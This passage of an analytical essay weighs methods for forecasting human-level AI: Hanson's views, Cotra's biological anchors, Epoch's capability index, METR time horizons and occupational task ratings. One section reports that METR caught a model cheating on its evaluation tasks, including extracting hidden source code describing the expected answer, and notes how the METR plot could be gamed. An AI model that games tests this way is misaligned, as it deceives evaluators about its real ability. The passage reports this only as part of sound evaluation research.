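He also argued that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that most of it comes from many small improvements. He noted that the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations in any field, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time. He thought AlphaGo looked like a lump, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. Someone defending a constant rate of progress could say the same of language models. Any fourteen-year window that contains a big step will show faster progress than the long-run average, and slower years may follow.

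This is a reasonable warning about extending the recent pace, but it describes what has already happened less well. Hanson's complaint about earlier demonstrations was that people failed to appreciate the range of tasks and environments a general intelligence has to handle. A chess program handles only one task, while the same language model can translate, write an essay, answer a question about law and attempt an ARC puzzle, so present systems differ from their predecessors in precisely this range. Shapira prefers to measure AI by how many domains it has entered and how strong it is in each, and sees that trend accelerating. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters, himself included, expected less progress over the previous eighteen months than there was.

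Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, is sceptical about imminent mass job loss but not about rapid progress in AI capabilities. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's job, and that factors other than capability also matter when people put AI to work. But he also says that capabilities in software engineering and AI research are advancing very rapidly. His argument about jobs is therefore compatible with rejecting the assumption that AI progresses at a constant speed.

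Hanson's later statements have moved away from the fields on his list. Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (12 July 2024) discussed his debate with Shapira. By Shapira's account, Hanson said that AGI could take a hundred years, basing this on how quickly machines were replacing people in jobs. In an undated answer that mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as demonstrations then in the news, Hanson gave a median estimate of about 2150. He said he was pretty sure human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years and would happily bet on it. An undated episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution has a chapter headed "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" and another on chess and routine benchmarks as poor predictors of how AI performs in the economy, though the producers may have worded the headings.

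Jobs are a sensible measure, and good test scores can't inflate them. But adoption takes time, so jobs can change slowly while ability changes fast. The new measure gives Hanson a separate reason to expect a late date for human-level AI, but it doesn't justify the assumption that language and reasoning would keep advancing at their pre-2012 rate.

### Speed and distance

The evidence from language is strong enough to reject a constant speed of progress in that field. The evidence from abstract reasoning also suggests that the speed changed, though puzzles are only part of that field. The evidence from grasping does little to show whether the speed was constant.

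The timing of the change is less clear. For analogical reasoning to go from 5% in 2012 to human level in 2026 on one steady exponential, its speed would have to double about every three and a quarter years. Half of its progress between 1992 and 2012 would then have come in the last three and a quarter years, and Mitchell would surely have noticed that, but she reported no acceleration. So if the field is anywhere near human level now, either the speedup mostly came after she answered or the field had already covered more than 5% by 2012. The first explanation fits the recent acceleration that Kelley, Kautz and Legault reported in 2015 and 2016.

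We can know that a field sped up without knowing how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered. Suppose everyone agreed that natural language processing had moved three times as far in the thirteen years since 2013 as in the twenty years before, and that it would continue at the average speed of those thirteen years. They could still disagree about how much distance remained, and therefore about how long it would take.

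| Covered by 2013 | Covered by 2026 | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | about 4 |
| 10% | 40% | 26 |
| 5% | 20% | about 69 |

All three rows contain the same speedup, so evidence about the pace since 2013 cannot favour one over another. To choose between four years and sixty-nine, a forecaster needs a measure of progress on which the position of human level is known.

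## Comparing computers with the computing power of the brain

The human brain is a working example of human-level intelligence. If forecasters knew how much computing it does, they could use that amount as a threshold for machines and measure progress toward it with decades of good records of computing power.

### Matching the brain's speed

In the simplest version of the method, the forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs per second and extrapolates how much computing power a given sum will buy. The forecast is the first year in which someone can afford a machine that matches the brain's computing power.

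A count of synapses, the connections between neurons, gives a rough figure. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report she wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites an estimate that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each handles a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. Nobody knows how many computer operations one signal is worth, but Cotra's central estimate for the whole brain is about 10^15 operations a second. (Emulating a brain in detail could take far more.)

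Suppose an affordable machine now performs 10^12 operations a second, and the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years. The machine has to become 1,000 times as powerful, which takes 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 years. The number of signals ranges over a factor of 200, which corresponds to about 15 years at this rate.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 and predicted human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each estimated a date in the late 2020s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

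Moravec's first date proved wrong even though the hardware was available. The American supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10^15 operations a second in 2008, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. *Bio Anchors* summarises an argument by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that Moravec ignored the training phase. An adult brain is the product of evolution and years of learning, and a forecast based on its speed leaves out the computing needed to produce such a system.

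Kurzweil's and Legg's dates may still turn out to be right, but this wouldn't be strong evidence for the method. It gave three answers spread over thirty years, so one of them was fairly likely to be close.

### Six guesses about training

To address the omission, Cotra's model estimates how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This could come before human-level AI, because machines that only complement human workers might be enough.

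She made six guesses, which she called anchors, about the amount of computing. The lifetime anchor starts from the computing a brain does while a person grows up. The evolution anchor starts from the computing of all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms. The genome anchor assumes a system with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The other three, which she weighted most heavily, assume a neural network of the kind used in 2020, scaled up to the size of a brain. They differ in the horizon, which is how long the network acts before it gets feedback on how well it did.

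The lifetime anchor starts from the number of operations a human brain performs by about age 32. At 10^15 operations a second, that is about 10^24 operations over 10^9 seconds. But engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that Cotra puts the median for this anchor at about 10^28 operations and gives the anchor a weight of only 5%.

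Adjustments of this sort have a weakness that went largely unnoticed until 2026. Cotra judged that technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. They therefore can't show how much computing the algorithms of 2020 in particular would need. Repeating the exercise in 2040 would give a similar requirement, although in the model, better algorithms will have cut it by a factor of almost 200 by then.

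### One anchor in numbers

The short-horizon neural network illustrates how the rest of the model works. Cotra assumed that a transformative network would perform 10^16 operations per second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for 2020 designs being cruder than the brain.

She then estimated its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they produce an output, and a network working at human speed might produce 0.1 to 10 outputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a network performing 10^16 operations a second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

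Larger networks need more training data, and the full formula is

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The number of data points is K × P^α, where K and α are based on how the data needs of existing networks grow with size.

With a short horizon, the median is about 10^31 operations. Dividing by F gives 10^15 seconds of experience, or about 32 million years. With a horizon of several years, the median rises to about 10^38 operations, or about 320 trillion years of experience. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

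### From a requirement to a date

OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so even the short-horizon network would need 100 million times as many. Three trends could close the gap: developers spend more on training, computing gets cheaper, and better algorithms need fewer operations to get the same result. Forecasters multiply the three together and call the result effective compute.

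Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and that spending would rise steeply until the mid-2020s and then double about every two and a half years. Together with falling hardware prices, these assumptions put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the model gave very different dates when some of its inputs came from superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the training requirement as separate from the model's forecasts of price, spending and efficiency. The comparison kept Cotra's training requirement and replaced some of those forecasts.

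| Year | Chance that the computing is affordable, Cotra's inputs | With superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% | about 3% |
| 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |
| 2100 | about 78% | 61% |

The median moved to about 2080, almost thirty years later, and the largest part of the difference came from slower expected growth in spending. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance when asked directly in Hadshar and colleagues' survey. That question defined transformative AI by a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, so they may have doubted that affordable computing would produce transformative AI, or that such AI would speed up growth that much.

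### The inputs against the record

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares Cotra's forecast with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

Her forecasts of hardware prices and spending were fairly close, but she left out that developers would also run their training for longer. With longer training included, the computing used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, which is coincidentally the same as her forecast for all the factors combined. Data on individual companies show similar rates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, though this total also includes computing for experiments and serving customers.

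Cotra's big error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about threefold a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image recognition, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computing needed to match the best result of 2012 fell 44-fold in seven years. It halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test with a clear score, but could not yet do that for transformative AI.

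Astral Codex Ten says the remaining error arose because the image-recognition task was easy. Later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, than on tasks at the edge of what AI can do.

A simplified version of the model makes it easy to calculate each error's effect. It starts from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020 and assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate. The forecast of 3.6-fold growth, including a 30% gain from algorithms, implies 2.8-fold growth in computing itself.

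| Yearly growth in effective compute | Reaches 10^31 | Reaches 10^35 | Reaches 10^38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast (3.6-fold) | 2034 | 2042 | 2047 |
| Computing corrected (4.7-fold) | 2032 | 2038 | 2042 |
| Algorithms corrected (8.3-fold) | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Both corrected (10.7-fold) | 2028 | 2032 | 2035 |

For the middle threshold, correcting only the estimate for algorithms makes the date nine years earlier, and correcting only the estimate for computing makes it four years earlier. If Cotra had used the 68% from the image-recognition paper without lowering it, the date would have been 2038, so her caution accounts for a little less than half of the algorithmic error.

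The first row still gives an earlier date than her actual median, probably because she assumed that spending would grow more slowly after 2025. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year until 2025 and 2.3-fold a year afterwards, it reaches 10^35 around 2050. Spending growth has to slow eventually, because no company can keep at least doubling its spending every year, and a date of 2032 is based on the assumption that it won't slow before then.

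Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors cancelled out and left an average close to the most plausible one. This is true of the median, but the choice would have mattered much more to a forecaster who relied on a single anchor. At the growth Cotra expected, the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors give dates thirteen years apart, a bigger difference than correcting both growth rates makes to the date for the middle threshold. At 10.7-fold growth, the dates are only seven years apart.

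### How fast algorithms improve now

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed fourfold.

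MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher range, 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures how little computing later models needed to match an earlier model's ability, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. The threefold figure comes mostly from 2012 to 2023 and from the main run alone. Catching up may also be easier than advancing. If one developer uses far more computing than necessary to reach some level of ability, the next developer to reach it will seem to have made a huge algorithmic gain.

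The anchors give a reason not to put the higher range straight into Cotra's model. If algorithms had improved even 16-fold a year since 2023, effective compute would have passed the short-horizon requirement of 10^31 by about the end of 2025, yet there has been no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Either the short-horizon anchor is too low, or catch-up progress measures something different from the efficiency gains the model needs. The lifetime anchor has a similar problem even without the higher range, since effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year reached that anchor's requirement of 10^28 around 2025.

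### What the retrospectives disagree about

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that included AI's contribution to AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 and got about 2030, which the retrospective attributes to Epoch AI's growth figures.

But Crox also changed the threshold. Starting from a version that gave 2040, the faster growth alone moved the date to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the training requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, because he estimated that the systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That share is a rough judgement, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. So his result doesn't show that correcting the growth rates alone would have made the original model give 2030.

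Some critics had noticed early that the forecast of algorithmic progress was the model's weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected mainly that the model depended on hardware improving indefinitely, but also noted that its algorithmic forecast was based on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used a single fixed number for each rate, such as the fall in computing prices. Astral Codex Ten agrees that using a range for each rate might have shown how much the result depended on algorithms. As it was, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive by the date that is now the median forecast.

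A commenter suggested a less innocent explanation, that social pressure had fixed a respectable date in advance and Cotra would have adjusted some other input if this one had been higher. Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten comments that she had little choice because there was only one usable study of algorithmic progress. The commenter answered that her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Those changes show that she had more room than Alexander allowed, but not that anyone used it to reach a preferred date. Cotra's more recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she wrote that her January predictions about AI software engineering already felt much too conservative a month or so later.

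### Whether training finds the program

The oldest objection to all these forecasts is that a computer as powerful as a brain is no use without the right program, as Roadrunner clearly shows. Defenders of the forecasts reply that nobody has to write the program, because developers can search for it by training a network. They choose the network and a way of scoring its outputs, and training adjusts the parameters until the scores improve.

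Developments since 2020 favour the reply. Developers have obtained large, fairly predictable gains by training bigger networks with more computing power, and language models learned to translate and program without anyone writing rules for either. Cotra's forecast included this mechanism, which Moravec's lacked, and Astral Codex Ten is right to credit her for betting on it.

Under this reply, people still have a lot to invent, because computing finds the program only if researchers keep finding better ways to search. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, with a 3.6-fold increase in computing and a threefold improvement in algorithms, algorithms contribute nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The two contributions are hard to separate, since some improvements help only large networks and appear in the data as better algorithms only because developers could afford to train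 at that scale.

Yudkowsky expected that a new approach to AI would make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, sees no such break so far. Since 2024, developers have made models much better by letting them do more computing while they work on an answer, which a measure of training computing doesn't count. Alexander thinks this change is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude, while critics of his retrospective say it is the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. The change did add a source of progress that Cotra's model left out. But extra computing per answer costs money every time someone uses the system, so it can't easily replace many more orders of magnitude of training computing.

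The harder question is whether training works when feedback is slow. A guess at the next word is easy to score, but a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. Cotra used "horizon" to mean the time before a network gets feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. She expected, for instance, that a network could learn to handle customer service calls from feedback on much shorter stretches than a whole call. Astral Codex Ten mixes up the two meanings when it considers the short-horizon anchor refuted because models can already do tasks that take people seconds, and even hours, without being human-level.

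If models that learned mostly from short pieces of text can now do hours of work, training feedback may not have to take as long as the task, which would favour the lower anchors. But developers have also begun to train models on longer problems, so the evidence is mixed.

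## Extrapolating measured capabilities

Forecasters can measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend. Unlike forecasting from computing power, this method doesn't require an estimate of how much computing a given level of ability requires.

The simplest measure is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that many models attempt. But a benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, though GPT-2 was far more capable. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Models approach the maximum score on most benchmarks within years or even months, so a single benchmark is rarely useful for long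 enough to estimate a long-run rate.

### Linking many tests into one scale

Ho and colleagues get a longer record by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with the numbers rescaled, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The formula is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when the tasks are about equally hard, because scores rise quickly once models reach that difficulty. With a slope of 4, scores go from 10% to 90% as capability rises by 1.1 units, which takes the leading models about two years at their average pace.

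Overlapping tests put old and new models on the same scale. If an old model scores 12% and a newer one 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, the formula puts the old model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the newer one a unit above it, so they are two units apart. If the newer model also has a score on a harder test, any third model scored on that test can be placed on the same scale, even if it shares no test with the old model. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, finding the numbers that best reproduced 1,324 scores. They used WinoGrande to fix the scale's zero point and unit size, which are arbitrary.

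On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. When Ho and colleagues allowed the pace to change once, the best fit had it rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. But on artificial data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

Ho and colleagues also tested how well a forecast from the start of September 2024 would have done. A straight line through the data up to then was slightly too low over the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. They chose the date as an especially hard test of the method, so a small miss is a fairly good result.

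That result covers only one year, however. A forecaster who assumed the slower pace of 0.35 units a year when the true pace was 0.69 would be off by a third of a unit after one year and by 1.7 units after five, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The pace may have changed again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a figure from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier rate may already include the speed-up of 2024. The figure covers models Anthropic hasn't released, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

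A single capability score hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that uses images. A bigger problem for forecasting is that no point on the scale marks human level, so the scale can show how fast models are improving but not how far they still have to go. Ho and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a capability of 3 would mean.

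### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's 50% time horizon, defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The current set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than twenty hours. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times come mainly from paid professionals with about five years' experience, who work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the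 times for their successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. These people don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less.

Most of the human completion times for the longest tasks are estimates. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

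Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the same S shape as the one that Ho and colleagues use, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. Suppose that for some model the fit is

log-odds of success = 4 − 0.6 × log₂(minutes)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. At a 50% chance of success they are zero, so log₂(minutes) = 4 ÷ 0.6 = 6.67, and the 50% horizon is about 100 minutes. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so the log-odds are ln 4 = 1.39. Then log₂(minutes) = (4 − 1.39) ÷ 0.6 = 4.36, and the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes.

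| Success rate required | Task length | Doublings below the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 100 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | about 20 minutes | 2.3 |
| 90% | 8 minutes | 3.7 |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 7.7 |

If the slope of the curve stays the same as models improve, the horizon doubles equally fast at every success rate. Critics usually object to the 50% horizon because nobody would employ a person who failed half the time, but under this assumption a stricter requirement only delays the date. With a doubling time of 131 days, the model in the example would complete 100-minute tasks 80% of the time after about ten months, and 99% of the time after 2.7 years.

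METR finds similar trends in the 50% and 80% time horizons. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The delay of 2.7 years is probably too short, since models fail easy tasks more often than the curve predicts.

Near a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can differ greatly from task to task. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for those.

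### Which years to average

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the new task set, METR gets the same doubling time over the whole period, but a much shorter one if it includes only the later models.

| Start of the record | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
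| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 300-fold |

The last row implies more than twenty times as much growth over two years as the first. The later start better reflects how developers work now, but it leaves fewer models for estimating the trend.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, it was 165 days with the older set and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but says it selected the tasks without rigid criteria.

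Equal multiples of task length may also not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, about an hour. The models of 2023 and 2024 were therefore improving over the range where longer tasks are barely harder, and a trend that starts there overstates how fast their ability grew.

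This can't explain the pace since then. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. The best models' horizons were already close to an hour when that period began.

The ECI data also support a speed-up. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well:

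horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Steady gains in capability therefore correspond to exponential growth in task length. The pace before April 2024 implies a doubling time of 6.4 months and the later pace one of 3.3 months, close to METR's figures for the records that start in 2019 and 2024. The match in absolute speed is expected, because Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to METR's horizons. The change of pace is better evidence, because they measured it from a separate and much wider set of tests.

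### How precise the horizons are

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that the fit had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and there are few long tasks to constrain the fit. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and gave Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR calculated the doubling times in the table above before this correction. Because the correction lowered recent models' horizons more than those of early models, it should make the doubling times slightly longer.

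The same analysis shows how much other reasonable choices change the result for Opus 4.6.

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Pretending that it passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

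The second row is odd because better results give a lower horizon. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and without them it is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. The drop without public tasks comes almost entirely from a handful of AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

A small number of tasks can matter this much because there are so few at any one length. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the older data had only 14 tasks that take one to four hours, the range that the best models' horizons fell in during 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even unintentionally.

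The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by a factor of 2.2. At a doubling time of 89 to 131 days, that amounts to three and a half to five months of progress, so a constant error in the horizon has little effect on a long-run forecast. An error in the doubling time would have a much larger effect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for uncertain human times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and the doubling time could change.

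These reassurances apply only where there are enough hard tasks. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its task set has in effect become saturated, as ordinary benchmarks do.

Horizon estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model's horizon is 11.3 hours. The horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they are counted as successes.

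METR considers none of these figures robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. Counting cheating as failure is sensible for predicting what the model will do when someone gives it a job, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly, because a cheating attempt doesn't show whether an honest one would have worked.

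### Clean tests and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and definite answers, and they need no cooperation with other people. METR calls them much cleaner than most paid work. It found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it. In other fields it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so an eight-hour horizon in software doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in every job.

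Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's, and that the gap is growing. He says the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the trend overstates how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are. But four months at one company is a short record, and staff choose which tasks to hand over. If they give better models harder problems, measured success can stay flat while ability rises.

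METR's newest results, published on 20 November 2026, include longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities still grow exponentially, but models are weaker at work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A result of zero shows a real weakness, but it can't give a rate of progress without later results on the same task, for the same reason that FrontierMath couldn't distinguish between the first GPT models.

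Both measures also omit running costs. Ho and colleagues leave price and speed out of their scale, and METR's horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how much it costs to run the model. If each doubling of the horizon takes more computing per task, the horizon could keep growing even after the longest tasks cost more than a worker's wages. This wouldn't affect a threshold that only requires ability, but high-level machine intelligence also has to be cheaper than human workers. A forecaster who uses that definition needs the trend in horizon at a fixed cost.

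### Ratings by experienced workers

Mertens and colleagues tested models on a much wider range of work. They started from a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation and kept those where GPT-4 judged that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of these tasks, each with all the information needed to complete it. 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 responded to the examples, with each answer limited to 700 words.

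People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 and were not told that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The final data contain 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. Across all models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, about 50% at least an 8, and 27% a 9.

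Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. In METR's data, success falls about four times as steeply with length. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason is probably that their own tasks are less deterministic and draw on a wider mix of skills.

Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than any of METR's figures. But because the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a small rise in success at every length greatly increases the length of task models can do at a given rate.

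Changes in the chance of success on a task of fixed length measure progress better than the doubling time does. The figures from Mertens and colleagues imply that the odds of success grow about 1.4-fold a year. For METR's tasks, a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days imply that the odds grow more than fivefold a year. So progress on this broader work looks much slower than progress on METR's tasks, although the doubling time alone would suggest the opposite. Mertens and colleagues also prefer to measure the pace by success rates for this reason.

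The study's 2030 projection of 88% to 97% was for minimally sufficient quality. It falls to 85% to 96% for the quality of an average worker, and to 78% to 91% for superior quality. The study describes the projection as an upper bound because it assumes that recent progress continues, while the cost of further scaling and the physical limits of hardware could slow that progress. Most of the observed success rates were between 44% and 67%, so the forecast also relies on the shape of the curve in a range with little data. Every example was self-contained, so the study leaves out work that requires people to find information themselves, edit files or go back and forth with colleagues.

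The workers rated only answers from models, so the study doesn't show how often an experienced colleague's answer would have got a 7. The estimate of when models would match experienced people on these tasks depends heavily on that rate. At the measured pace, it would happen around 2029 if people would succeed 90% of the time, but not until about 2036 if they would succeed 99% of the time. Going from 90% to 99% takes models more than six years, while going from 70% to 90% takes less than four.

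## Turning a trend into an arrival date

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it in February 2026. To get a date from this, a forecaster has to choose a task length that would count as human level and a growth rate for the horizon. A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times the February horizon, or log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away.

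| Doubling time | Until one working month | Until one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 11 months (early 2027) | 22 months (late 2027) |
| 4 months | 15 months (spring 2027) | 30 months (mid-2028) |
| 207 days (close to the original seven-month trend) | 26 months (spring 2028) | 50 months (spring 2030) |

All six dates start from the same measurement but are up to three years apart. None of them is a date for human-level AI, since most of METR's tasks involve software.

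### How long a task has to be

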